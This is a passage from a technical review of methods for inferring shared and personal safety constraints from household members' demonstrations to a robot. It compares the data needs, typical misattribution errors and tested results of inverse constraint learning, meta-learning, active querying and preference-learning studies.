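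Liu and Zhu used 50 training tasks and ten new ones, with one demonstration for each new task. In the first experiment, a drone had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and the positions of both varied between tasks. The researchers trained and scored the method in a simulator, then ran the learned policy on a physical drone. In the other three experiments, simulated robots had to reach a target speed within limits on their posture.

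| Method | Drone success | Drone violations | Swimmer violations | Half-cheetah violations | Walker violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned reward and costs | 96% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| One demonstration, no earlier tasks | 62% | 16% | 22% | 28% | 26% |
| One model fitted to all earlier tasks, then adapted | 71% | 11% | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| Meta-learned reward only | 45% | 33% | 35% | 31% | 42% |

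The third row is the most useful comparison because that method had the same demonstrations and also learned both a reward and costs. Pooling the earlier tasks helped a little, but training for quick adaptation helped much more.

The "one demonstration" in these results is the amount used for a new task, after the learner has trained on 50 others. Each training task had one demonstration for adaptation and 50 more for evaluation in the drone experiment, or 64 more in the other experiments, for a total of 2,550 or 3,250 demonstrations. If each person in the home were treated as a task, four people would be a very small training set compared with 50 tasks. A manufacturer could collect data in many homes and adapt the trained model to a new one, but Liu and Zhu varied goals, obstacles and limits and did not test differences between people.

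The error on a new task is also provably small if its expert behaves similarly to the experts in training. Similarity depends on how often the experts visit each state and take each action, so rare situations have little effect on it. Someone who differs from everyone else only while the child is in the corner would count as very similar, and a small average error could still include a mistake on every trip with the child there.

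### Choosing which demonstrations to request

The robot can also learn from less data by asking for informative trips. In the table of assumptions above, lengthening the counter route to 6 m reduced the number of occurrences needed from three to one.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, turn this into an algorithm for unknown obstacles. It represents the constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The data come from places where a path presses against the edge of the forbidden region, since the conditions for an optimal path reveal where the edge is and which way it faces. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

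1. Draw several constraints that are plausible given the demonstrations so far.
2. On the edge of each one, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest safe path between them should brush against that point. The algorithm tries one pair for an edge that bulges outward and another for an edge that curves inward.
4. Request a demonstration for each pair and update the estimate.

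The comparison method used random starts and goals. The researchers scored both methods by the share of sampled points each correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system and constraint | Active choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped constraint | 99.19% | 94.23% |

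For the third constraint, active choice reduced the share of misclassified points from about 5% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, where random trips seldom go. Qiu and colleagues also report fewer errors for a seven-jointed robot arm, in simulation and on hardware, but give no accuracy figures for it.

The algorithm's demonstrator is a program that computes a locally optimal path between any start and goal it receives, but a person may refuse or take a careless route. The method also assumes one constraint for all demonstrations, so in a home it could choose *where* Ana should walk but not whether to ask Ana or Ben. For a rule about a rare situation, the most useful trips to request would be those made while the child is in the corner. Three of those would replace the 60 ordinary ones, but staging them would be unsafe.

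### Inferring a partner's limits from one to eight demonstrations

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy grows with the number of demonstrations when the constraint belongs to one agent. A helper robot watches two other robots carry an object together. One of them has an unknown limitation, such as a joint that cannot turn past a certain angle. The helper then replaces the other robot and has to carry an object around obstacles with the limited one.

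The helper starts with a list of possible limitations and scores each one by how well it predicts the actions of both robots. The second robot's actions are informative because it may compensate for its partner's limitation, which can hide that limitation in the partner's own movements. The table shows the error in the inferred limits as a normalized distance from the true limits, where 0 is perfect.

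| Demonstrations | Carrying a rod in a plane (2,665 candidates) | Two fixed arms (172 candidates) | Two arms on mobile bases (475 candidates) | Mobile bases, limited partner's actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.130 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.042 |

Two demonstrations were almost enough for the rod, but the mobile arms needed all eight. For the fixed arms, demonstrations after the second did not measurably reduce the error, which stayed at 0.019. With eight demonstrations, the helper completed 93%, 85% and 63% of the new tasks in the three settings, close to the 96%, 89% and 70% it completed when Ye and colleagues gave it the true limits.

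These numbers are far below 60 because the problem is much easier. The helper knows the goals, the physics, the full list of possible limitations and the rule the robots use to choose actions, and it sees every movement. The constraints are also physical limits, not norms. A damaged joint restricts a robot whether or not a child is in the room, so the helper doesn't have to wait for a rare situation. A robot that cannot make a movement also never makes it by accident. The study was done entirely in simulation, with three limitations per setting.

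### Data sizes in the main experiments

"Tested" in the table means researchers used this amount in an experiment, though less might also have worked. "Proven" means that a theorem gives the amount under its own assumptions.

| Work | Data | Inferred | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | 100 demonstrations on an 81-cell grid | One constraint set | Tested |
| Kim and colleagues | Demonstrations for 10 goals in one maze | One constraint for all tasks | Tested |
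| Kim and colleagues | As many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs | One constraint, completely | Proven |
| Lindner and colleagues | About 200 demonstrations | A safe set for all demonstrators | Tested |
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | 20 tasks, one 50-step demonstration each | A reward for each task | Tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 labelled strategies | Common and strategy-specific rewards | Tested |
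| Shah and colleagues (MOCI) | 20 trajectories from two types | One constraint set, a reward for each type | Tested |
| Qiao and colleagues (MMICRL) | Two or three types on each grid | Constraints for each type | Tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions | A mixture of rewards | Tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2M\|S\| − 1 actions per demonstration for M components | A mixture of rewards | Proven sufficient, if the distribution of demonstrations is known |
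| Kausik and colleagues | 1,000 trajectories from two types | Type labels | Tested |
| Kausik and colleagues | A number that grows with 1/f_min² and 1/Δ⁸ | Type labels | Proven sufficient |
| Liu and Zhu | 50 earlier tasks with 51 or 65 demonstrations each, then one for a new task | Reward and costs of the new task | Tested |
| Qiu and colleagues | An initial set plus two rounds of requests, by default | One obstacle constraint | Tested |
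| Ye and colleagues | 1 to 8 demonstrations | One partner's physical limits | Tested |

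## Why is rare careful behavior misattributed?

Careful behavior can be rare because only one person in the home takes a precaution, or because everyone takes it but only in a situation that seldom comes up. The robot should follow the rule only with that person in the first case, and with everyone whenever the situation arises in the second.

Without names or context, recordings from two homes with different rules can look identical. In one home, a person who never carries a hot kettle through the play corner makes 5% of the trips, and people without any rule make the rest. The share of trips that go around the counter is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.269, or 31%. In the other home, the child is in the corner on 5% of trips. Nobody crosses it then, and nobody follows a rule the rest of the time, so the share is also 31%. (All kitchen examples in this section are invented and use the usual routes and β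 = 1.) If the robot treats every trip as separate, it can't tell the two homes apart, however many trips it records. It has to know which trips the same person made, or where the child was.

### One careful person among several

Suppose only Ana has the corner rule. A pooled model with hard constraints drops the rule as soon as anyone else crosses, because the crossing gives the rule a likelihood of zero. The chance that the rule remains is 27% after one trip by somebody else, 7% after two and 2% after three. MOCI, the mixture model by Shah and colleagues, also drops the rule, because it can only constrain states that no demonstration visits.

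A hierarchical model keeps Ana's constraints separate from the others', but it uses their habits to interpret hers. If the robot has learned that private rules are rare in this home (α = 0.06) and that the corner rule is not shared, one trip around the counter raises the probability that Ana has the corner rule to only 19%, and three trips raise it to 77%. For habits that vary by degree, such as clearance, the model pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, so the estimate for an unusually careful person stays too low until she has made many trips.

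A mixture model can absorb Ana's trips into the majority type. Suppose the robot records 40 evenings with four kettle trips each, and Ana makes the trips on two of them. Adding a second type for her evenings would improve the log-likelihood by about 2.7 on average. The Bayesian information criterion, which Zhu and colleagues use to choose the number of types, doubles this gain to 5.4 but subtracts 7.4 for the two extra parameters. It therefore selects a single type that goes around the counter on 31% of trips, which corresponds to a corner penalty of 0.18. The model then represents Ana's strict rule as a dislike of the corner shared by the whole household and equivalent to 18 cm of extra walking. Two types start to score better at about 60 evenings, three of them Ana's.

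Even a model that identifies Ana's type may record her rule as a preference. If people can differ only in their rewards, as in MOCI, the model has to represent her rule as a penalty for crossing. Suppose she makes n trips and goes around the counter every time. If the learner's prior is equivalent to having seen one crossing and one detour, which keeps the penalty finite, it estimates her crossing rate as 1/(n + 2). This corresponds to a penalty of 1 + log(n + 1).

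| Ana's trips, all around the counter | Learned penalty | Predicted crossings, usual kitchen | Predicted crossings, counter route 6 m long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 8% | 65% |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.1% | 2% |

The penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of trips, so the model can predict Ana's everyday behavior accurately long before it is safe to use when the detour gets longer.

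### A precaution that everyone takes, but rarely

Suppose all four people follow the rule, but only while the child is in the corner. If the state does not include the child's position, a pooled model cannot ban crossing the corner, because the demonstrations contain many crossings.

Adding the child's position makes it possible to express the rule, but the greedy algorithm may still leave it out. The ban improves the log-likelihood by 1.31 on a trip with the child there and changes nothing on other trips. If the child is there on 5% of trips, the average improvement is 0.066, which is below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results. Collecting more trips at the same rate doesn't change this average. A threshold of 0.05, as in MOCI's ablation, would admit the rule, but not if the child were there on only 3% of trips. The false ban on the pantry in an earlier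 example scored 0.13 because every trip contributed to it.

Using the total improvement instead of the average would eventually admit the child rule, but it would also admit more bans on places that people haven't visited yet.

A hierarchical model can wrongly attribute a shared precaution to one person. Suppose Ana makes tea in the early evening, while the child is playing, and the others carry the kettle after the child's bedtime. The recordings don't show where the child is, only that Ana always avoids the corner and the others often cross it. With the earlier probabilities (0.1 for a shared rule, 0.2 for a private one and 0.05 for an exemption), a shared rule with three exemptions is about 7,800 times less probable than a private rule of Ana's, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong explanation.

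If the robot does record the child's presence, the late trips no longer count against a shared rule. But Ana is the only person it has observed in the relevant situation, and the probability of a shared rule is 35%. A robot that acts on the most probable explanation would still treat the precaution as hers alone.

A latent-type model such as MMICRL can make a similar mistake when the trips are not labeled by person. If the state omits the child's position, the algorithm may group the trips made around the child into a "careful type", although the same people also made the other trips. If the robot then classifies Ben as ordinary, it will not take the precaution when it works for him.

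### When one person's caution becomes everyone's ban

The opposite error occurs because pooled methods tend to forbid places that no demonstrator has visited. When a cautious person supplies most of the demonstrations, the options she never uses become forbidden for everyone. If Ana makes 95% of the kettle trips, there is a 47% chance that nobody has crossed the corner after 20 trips, and an 11% chance after 60.

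Inefficient behavior can have the same effect. Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method would learn constraints that make suboptimal demonstrations optimal. If Ben takes the long way because he is on the phone, the robot may infer that the short way is forbidden.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) explain in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that a single unfamiliar step can also make a whole trajectory look unsafe. Several methods estimate how likely each step is to be safe and multiply these values over the trajectory. If nine steps have a value of 0.99 and one unfamiliar step has 0.1, the product is 0.09, and the robot avoids the entire trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that this can make an agent very conservative. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a high reward makes a trajectory attractive even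 though some of its steps are only about 50% likely to be safe.

Their algorithm, SafeQIL, evaluates individual steps instead. In states outside the demonstrations, it pushes the value of an action below an estimate taken from the closest demonstrated state, and it favors actions that lead back to familiar states. This lets the robot recover from an unfamiliar step. But because the algorithm measures safety by resemblance to the demonstrations, a precaution that appears in very few of them may still get a low score.

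### Which errors have researchers measured?

| Error | Models at risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One careless trip erases a shared rule | Pooled models with hard constraints, MOCI | Follows from the likelihood; researchers measured a related effect in graded models |
| The estimate for a careful person moves toward the average | Hierarchical models | Follows from the equations |
| A few careful trips merge into the majority type | Mixtures and latent-type models | Follows from the equations; tests with rare types concern imitation |
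| A strict rule becomes a taste | Models in which only rewards differ | Follows from the equations |
| Unused options become bans for everyone | Pooled models, MOCI | False bans measured, mostly in simulation, but not with people who follow different rules |
| A shared precaution becomes one person's quirk | Hierarchical and latent-type models | Follows from the equations |

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the effect of careless demonstrations most directly. In its experiments, simulated experts took random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. Performance fell most for two methods that learn by distinguishing expert behavior from generated behavior. A maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although it too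 became much worse at 80%.

All these methods use graded constraints, so one violation doesn't reduce the likelihood to zero. The violations were also random, whereas in a household they might all come from Dov. A model that tracked who committed each violation could then keep the rule for the other three people.

Most experiments avoid the problem by removing careless trajectories in advance. The benchmark's standard procedure keeps only trajectories without violations, and the simulated-robot experiments in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* do the same. In the main MOCI experiment, the two types supplied ten trajectories each and could not enter the forbidden cells, so the experiment did not test a rare type or a careless one.

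### Soft constraints

A soft constraint limits an average, so one careless trip need not erase it. Gaurav and colleagues learn such constraints with a given reward and a fixed budget, by alternating two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while its average cost stays within the budget. Add it to the list of policies found so far.
2. Change the cost function so that the policies on the list become as expensive as possible, while the average cost of the demonstrations stays within the budget.

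Suppose the cost of the corner can be anything from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.05 per trip. If Dov crosses once in the household's 40 trips, the crossing rate is 2.5%, so the corner can still have the full cost of 1. At that cost, the rule still applies, but in a slightly weaker form that lets the robot cross on at most 5% of its own trips.

Soft constraints don't help when Ana is the only careful person. If all four people make equally many trips and the other three cross the corner on 73% of theirs, the average rate is 55%. To keep the demonstrations within the budget, the cost of the corner can then be at most 0.09, and at that cost the robot is allowed to cross on 55% of trips. Soft constraints therefore preserve a shared rule despite rare violations, but they still lose a rule that only one person follows, because they average over everyone's trips.

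On four simple simulated tasks, the error in the learned constraints was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the neural-network method ICRL. In gridworlds where the agent sometimes slipped, a little noise in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint, but a lot made it worse.

The method learns only one constraint function, and Gaurav and colleagues leave demonstrations from several experts to future work. They prove that an idealized version of the method ends with the expert's behavior if only one policy achieves the expert's reward. The practical version makes step 2 easier to compute but loses this guarantee. In principle, the method should also need more training time than its competitors.

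### Asking for a confidence level

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian et al.) lets the user decide how cautious the robot should be when data are scarce. In its motivating example, each trajectory has an unknown value φ, the fraction of people who would judge it safe. The method models uncertainty about φ with a beta distribution. At a 90% confidence level, it uses the value that φ exceeds with 90% probability.

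In the simplest case, where the distribution starts flat and each demonstration counts as one full observation, a route that appears in one safe demonstration gets a value of 0.32. The value rises to 0.81 after ten such demonstrations and 0.98 after a hundred. So a single crossing by Dov would do little to establish that the corner is safe. Harmless routes that people rarely use also get low values for the same reason.

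However, φ does not depend on who objects. A route that Ben, Carla and Dov accept and Ana rejects has a φ of 0.75, and so does a route that everyone accepts on three evenings out of four. The method can make the robot cautious about both routes, but it does not show whom the rule protects or when it applies.

The experiments used simulated robots and a driving simulator built from recordings of real traffic. At 70% confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30% in all the robot tasks except one, in which every method performed poorly. In a test with a walking robot and 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. In another test, with confidence fixed at 80%, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the robot's reward because the learned constraint became less restrictive.

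The method compares every practice trajectory with every demonstration, and the robot experiments took about 80 hours on a machine with two high-end graphics processors. The method also assumes a known reward and experts who never make mistakes. Subramanian and colleagues note that even a high confidence level cannot guarantee that the policy never breaks the true constraint.

### Context variables and heavier tails

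When a precaution depends on a rare situation, the most direct way to avoid misattributing it is to record the relevant circumstances. In the tea example, adding the child's position raised the probability of a shared rule from about 0.01% to 35%.

But recording more context creates more situations that people rarely visit, which raises the risk of false bans. Someone also has to think of the right variable. If the rule depends on whether the floor is wet, recording whether a child is present won't help.

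A prior with heavier tails corrects the estimate for a careful person because it allows a few people to be very different from the rest. The earlier clearance example used a group average of 0.5 m and a spread of 0.1 m between people. Suppose instead that 95% of people come from that distribution and 5% from one with the same average but a spread of 0.4 m. The table shows the estimates for someone whose trips average 0.9 m.

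| Trips | Normal prior | Heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 m | 0.62 m |
| 10 | 0.71 m | 0.78 m |
| 27 | 0.80 m | 0.87 m |

With three trips, the two priors give nearly the same estimate, because an ordinary person could easily have produced those trips. With more trips, the heavier-tailed prior pulls the estimate less strongly toward the average. The household's own data can't determine how heavy the tails should be, since there is an 81% chance that none of its four members comes from the wider group, so that figure would have to come from many other homes. None of the constraint experiments described so far tests such a prior, so the argument for it rests on the equations.

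### Counterfactual regularization

Instead of suspecting every unused option, Zhang and colleagues look for options that would have paid better than what the expert did. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, combines the standard conditions for an optimal path with invented alternatives, which it generates as follows:

1. Take a short stretch of a demonstration and add random noise to its actions, several times over.
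2. Use a model of the dynamics, learned from the same demonstrations, to predict where each altered version leads.
3. Keep the versions that would earn more than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come.
4. Train the constraint to mark those versions as forbidden.

As in the earlier grid method by Chou and colleagues, a better-paying alternative must break a constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal.

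In the kitchen, Ana's trip around the counter earns −3. The corner becomes suspect because it would have earned more (−2), but avoiding the pantry is not evidence of a rule, since it would have earned less (−5). One trip past the child is enough to make the corner suspect, whereas the maximum-entropy calculation required three.

But people do not always act optimally. Someone without any rule takes the counter route on 27% of trips, and each time the method would mistake that chance choice for a sign that the corner is forbidden. It would also mistake a person's dislike of stepping over toys for a rule, unless the given reward already included the dislike. The method also uses a single constraint for all the demonstrations, so Ana's and Dov's trips would still provide conflicting evidence about it.

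Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In four mazes, the overlap between the true and learned forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for the best competing method, ICSDICE. A simple planner that used the learned constraints spent 4% to 9% of its time in violation, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE.

On five robot tasks, Counterfactual KKT reduced average violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, but it earned a lower reward on three of them. It used only the 50,000 expert steps in each data set, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps from policies that might have been unsafe. The method needs a known, smooth reward, settings tuned separately for each environment, and learned dynamics that are accurate for movements nobody demonstrated.

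### Asking the person why

A question can separate explanations that would take many trips to distinguish. After Ana carries the kettle around the counter, the robot could ask:

- "Would you go this way if the corner were empty?" A yes makes a rule about the child less likely.
- "Would you still go this way if it took twice as long?" A no suggests a preference.
- "Should I do the same when I help Ben?" A yes suggests a shared rule.

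Suppose the robot is certain that Ana follows the rule but has observed nobody else. As in the earlier example without exemptions, the odds that the rule is shared are 0.56, a probability of 36%. If people answer the third question correctly 90% of the time, a "yes" multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to 83%. This is stronger evidence than establishing that a second person follows the rule, which multiplied the odds by five.

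The answer is less useful if people tend to think their own rules should apply to everyone. If half of those with a private rule would say yes, a yes raises the odds by a factor of only 1.8, to a probability of 50%. Asking Ben as well would help.

The user rankings in Papadimitriou and Brown's method come closest to this approach. They show how serious each violation is, but not why the person objects or whether the objection applies to others.

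People may also be unable to answer. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that experts often cannot put their constraints into words, which is why researchers turned to demonstrations. Ana may not know how close to the child is too close, even if she never gets that close. Short questions about particular cases may work better than asking her to state a rule, but they interrupt her and have to come when she can answer.

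### Acting on a 1% suspicion

The robot doesn't always have to know the right explanation before it acts. Suppose that breaking a real rule costs 100 and a needless detour costs 1. If the rule applies with probability p, ignoring it has an expected cost of 100p and respecting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The robot should respect the rule if

$$100p > 1 - p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{101} \approx 1\%.$$

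By this standard, many of the errors above are harmless as long as the robot keeps the probabilities instead of picking the most likely explanation. Ana's single trip gave her private rule a probability of only 19%, but that is 19 times the threshold. The 35% for a shared rule in the tea example is enough for the robot to take the precaution with Ben. So is the 16% from the earlier unlabelled careful trip.

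The decision rule cannot correct for a model that assigns high probability to the wrong answer. After one crossing, a pooled model with hard constraints gives the corner rule a probability of zero. The hierarchical model that lacked the child's position gave a shared rule a probability of about 0.01%. In both cases the robot would carry the kettle past the child.

The rule also requires small probabilities to be accurate, since an estimate of 0.5% leads to a different action from one of 2%. Subramanian and colleagues measured how well their method's probabilities matched the true share of safe trajectories, and the match was closer than an earlier Bayesian method's in four of five simulated tasks. But they grouped the probabilities into five equal bins, the lowest running from 0 to 20%, so the test cannot show whether a method distinguishes 1% from 10%.

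Some evidence suggests that acting on uncertain constraints works. The Bayesian method in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws several plausible constraints and requires the robot to satisfy all of them. Compared with the maximum-entropy method, which learns a single constraint, it had fewer violations on four of five robot tasks and earned more reward before a violation on four of five, though not the same four. The Bayesian method still broke the constraint in 59% of runs on its worst task.

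### Can a robot respect every suspected rule?

With a threshold of 1%, a robot may follow so many possible rules that it can no longer do its job. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to a rule against the corner and 2% each to rules against the counter route and the pantry. All three exceed the threshold, so a robot that considers each rule separately follows them all and never delivers the kettle.

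The robot can avoid this by comparing complete plans. A plan's expected penalty is its length plus 100 times the sum of the probabilities of the rules it might break. This is 2 + 10 = 12 for the corner route, 3 + 2 = 5 for the counter route and 5 + 2 = 7 for the pantry route, so the robot goes around the counter.

This solves the deadlock, but detours still accumulate. With 50 suspected rules, each with a 5% chance of being real, respecting all of them adds a penalty of about 48 for needless detours, while ignoring them has an expected penalty of 250. The detours are worthwhile if every violation really carries a penalty of 100. For rules whose violation carries a penalty of only 10, the threshold rises to 9%, so the robot can ignore those at 5%. If only five of the 50 rules protect someone from serious harm, the robot needs to respect only those five. Rankings like those Papadimitriou and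 Brown collect could help find them.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to measuring this problem, in its highway task. When the simulated experts followed both a speed limit and a minimum distance, the learned policies earned much lower rewards than with either constraint alone, and their violation rates stayed about the same. That experiment had only two constraints, both real, so it is weak evidence about what happens with dozens of doubtful ones. In the tests with one constraint, a method that adds heavy penalties to the reward had the lowest violation rates, at 14% for speed and 19% for distance. It also had by far the lowest rewards, at −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the Bayesian method.

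A robot that always takes the detour also gets no evidence from its own trips about whether the detour is necessary. If nobody else has occasion to break the rule either, its probability stays where it started. Asking then takes less effort than continued caution. If the robot puts the probability of a rule at 5%, respecting it for 100 trips means 95 needless detours on average. If people answer correctly 90% of the time, one "no, that's fine" lowers the probability to 0.6%, and the robot can drop the rule. If the initial probability is 10%, the same answer lowers it only to 1.2%, so the robot would have to ask a second person.

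## Has any of this been tested with real households?

No published study seems to have asked several members of one home to show or tell a robot their safety rules, or to have tested a model with shared and personal constraints on such a group. So nobody knows how often people who live together agree about rules like the one for the play corner. The 20% chance of a private rule in the kitchen examples is invented, and there is no measured figure to replace it.

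Researchers have tested the constraint methods in gridworlds, on simulated robots, and in only a few small experiments with people. In one of these, by Scobee and Sastry, 16 volunteers all walked around the same obstacle. The closest evidence about households comes from studies of families and care providers, and from systems that learn how individuals like their things arranged.

### Families and care providers

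*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) comes closest to recording a household's own views on safety. The researchers first interviewed a parent and a teenager from each family separately, for 20 minutes each. A week later, each family returned for a two-hour session about what AI agents could do for safety at home and which data they should receive. The study involved no robot demonstrations, but interviewing family members separately first is worth copying, because a teenager who has just heard a parent's rules may repeat them.

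In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), families lived with a robot that reminded them of their routines. Five families reported that it had trouble sensing the situation or which family members were present. Another family moved dinner to the patio for several nights, which made it hard for the robot to remind them about phone use at meals. The robot didn't learn safety rules. But the constraint models need the same information about people and context, and in a real home some of it will be missing or wrong.

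Other work starts from conflicts between people. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that mediates between a caregiver and a care recipient during a frailty assessment. The robot represents their preferences as arguments for and against an action and updates each argument's strength as new information arrives. The paper presents this as an alternative to learning from data and supports it with a case study. *RobotValues* (2026) evaluates household robots when human values conflict, using generated scenes instead of recordings of real families.

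People can also state their wishes directly. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at images and described how fast a robot should drive and how far it should stay from people and obstacles. Language models turned their answers into context-dependent rules. The study treated a minimum distance from people as a preference, though it could well be a safety rule. No robot carried out the rules during the user study.

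A planned study may supply more suitable recordings. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who care for older adults will teach household tasks to two robot arms. Participants will visit a realistic test home up to three times, and the team plans to publish the recordings. In the first two visits, participants will teach tasks from a common list, so the recordings should include different people doing the same tasks. But they will teach skills rather than prohibitions, and the plan doesn't call for several members of one household.

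### Shelf sorting with a common and a personal part

The model most like a split into common rules and personal deviations comes from research on tidying. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, predict whether a person wants two objects in the same container. A rating of 1 means together and 0 means apart. For person i and object pair p, the prediction is

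$$\hat r_{ip} = \mu + b_p + b_i + s_p \cdot t_i.$$

The average rating μ and the pair's tendency b_p describe the group. Salt and pepper, for example, usually go together, while candy and vinegar don't. The term b_i is a person's general tendency to put things together. The last term captures individual taste by multiplying a short list of numbers for the pair by another for the person. A penalty keeps all the terms except μ small, which has much the same effect as partial pooling.

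In one experiment, 15 people sorted 26 toys into at most six boxes, and the method inferred their preferences from the result. In a larger one, 1,284 people recruited online answered no, maybe or yes to questions about pairs of groceries. The table compares the method's errors after 12 answers from each test person with the errors from predicting the group's average for every pair.

| Prediction | Group average | Group and personal terms |
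|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49.8% | 64.6% |
| One step off (for example, maybe instead of yes) | 47.6% | 32.9% |
| Opposite of the person's answer | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Personalization made many more predictions exactly right, which is plainly useful for groceries. It hardly changed the number that were completely wrong (the last row), which would matter most if the answers were about safety. The group average avoids such errors partly by predicting "maybe" so often.

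Eight questions chosen to cover different kinds of pairs were about as useful as 12 random ones. Giving the model more parameters per person let it fit the known answers more closely but made its predictions worse, especially when it had few answers from that person. Once Abdo and colleagues had data from about 750 users, they could learn the group terms in advance and fit only the personal terms for a newcomer without losing accuracy. A robot in a home of four would need group terms learned elsewhere.

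### A plate, a fork and a glass near the edge

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) infer preferences from finished arrangements in *My House, My Rules*. Their neural network, NeatNet, compresses the scenes a person has arranged into a short preference vector, then uses the vector to place objects. During training, a penalty pulls every vector toward zero, the neutral preference. They collected arrangements from 75 people through an online simulator, trained the network on data from 67 people and tested it on data from the other eight.

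One of their tests uses real data to show the difference between common and personal habits. The researchers hid an object from a person's dinner table, and the network had to place it.

| Average error | Cup | Fork | Knife | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position among the training users | 11.4 cm | 15.1 cm | 13.5 cm | 1.6 cm |
| NeatNet | 5.7 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.4 cm | 2.0 cm |

People put the plate in nearly the same place, so the group average was slightly more accurate than the personal prediction. For the fork and knife, the average was off by more than 13 cm. Left-handed and right-handed users formed separate clusters in the network's preference space, and an average of the two probably matches neither group.

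When NeatNet reconstructed a scene that a person had already tidied, people rated the result 8.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for an exact copy of their own arrangement. Kapelyukh and Johns explain that the data from other users correct small inaccuracies in a person's placements. This helps when a fork is crooked, but their examples of personal taste include how far someone keeps fragile glasses from a shelf's edge, which they describe as a matter of risk tolerance. A model that treats an unusually large distance as an inaccuracy could move the glass closer to the edge, though the experiments didn't test this.

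### Three recent systems

*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns tidying preferences from instructions and from the changes people make to an arrangement. A language model summarizes these preferences in words and applies them to later tasks. The constraints in the title are limits on what is feasible, not safety rules. For example, objects can't overlap, and a container must be open before anything goes in.

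In a test with boxes and cylinders, the researchers set the preference themselves, so they could check the learned description against it. The description scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, but 0.47 when the model's prompt contained no examples. A harder test combined preferences from several chores in one room, but not from several people.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) infers which tasks a person wants help with by comparing the physical and mental demands of tasks the person does alone with those of tasks they hand to the robot. If someone never bends down but asks the robot to pick things up, the system learns to offer help with bending. In 29 of 30 trials with scripted laundry scenes, at least one of its two best suggestions suited both the person's pattern and the chore. Members of the research group played all the people in the test with a physical robot.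 The system learns only from the past seven days so that it can adapt when a person's condition changes. That window would be too short for a safety rule if the relevant situation came up every two weeks.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark with 37 individual preferences, such as picking a mug up by its handle. The robot is given each preference in words and through demonstrations. One preference is "Keep away from stove", which could just as well be a constraint in a home. The benchmark scores it as a preference, so the task takes priority when it conflicts with the preference.

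The strongest of six existing robot models completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about movement but scored 24% for satisfying the preference. Training on demonstrations raised the score across all kinds of preference to 82% in familiar scenes, but the score was 28% when the layout was new. Including demonstrations of the same tasks without the preference also helped, even when the total amount of data stayed the same.

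One experiment resembles the problem of separating a personal rule from a common one, although it concerned instructions and preferences and didn't involve different people. The robot learned preference A alone and A together with B, and then had to follow B alone. It completed 37.5% of the tasks and never satisfied B. If A stands for the household's rules and B for Ana's own, the robot couldn't separate Ana's rules from the household's, even though its training contained the information it needed. This may not matter in one home, since the robot needs A for Ben and both for Ana, but it would matter if Ana moved to a home with different common rules.

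| Work | What it learns | How it gets the information | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdo and colleagues | Preferences | Infers them from sorted toys; asks about groceries | 15 sorted toys, 1,284 answered questions |
| Kapelyukh and Johns | Preferences | Infers them from arrangements | 75, in a simulator |
| Li, Jiao and colleagues | Preferences, within physical limits | Instructions and people's adjustments | Mostly preferences set by the researchers |
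| Aliasghari and Nejat | Preferences for assistance | Infers them from actions and requests | Scripted scenes |
| *LIBERO-PeRM* | Preferences | Instructions in words, with demonstrations | Simulated robot; 15 people rated plausibility |

None of these systems infers safety constraints, and none of the tests compares members of the same household.

### A test with known rules

The following experiment is an illustration of how researchers could test the split directly.

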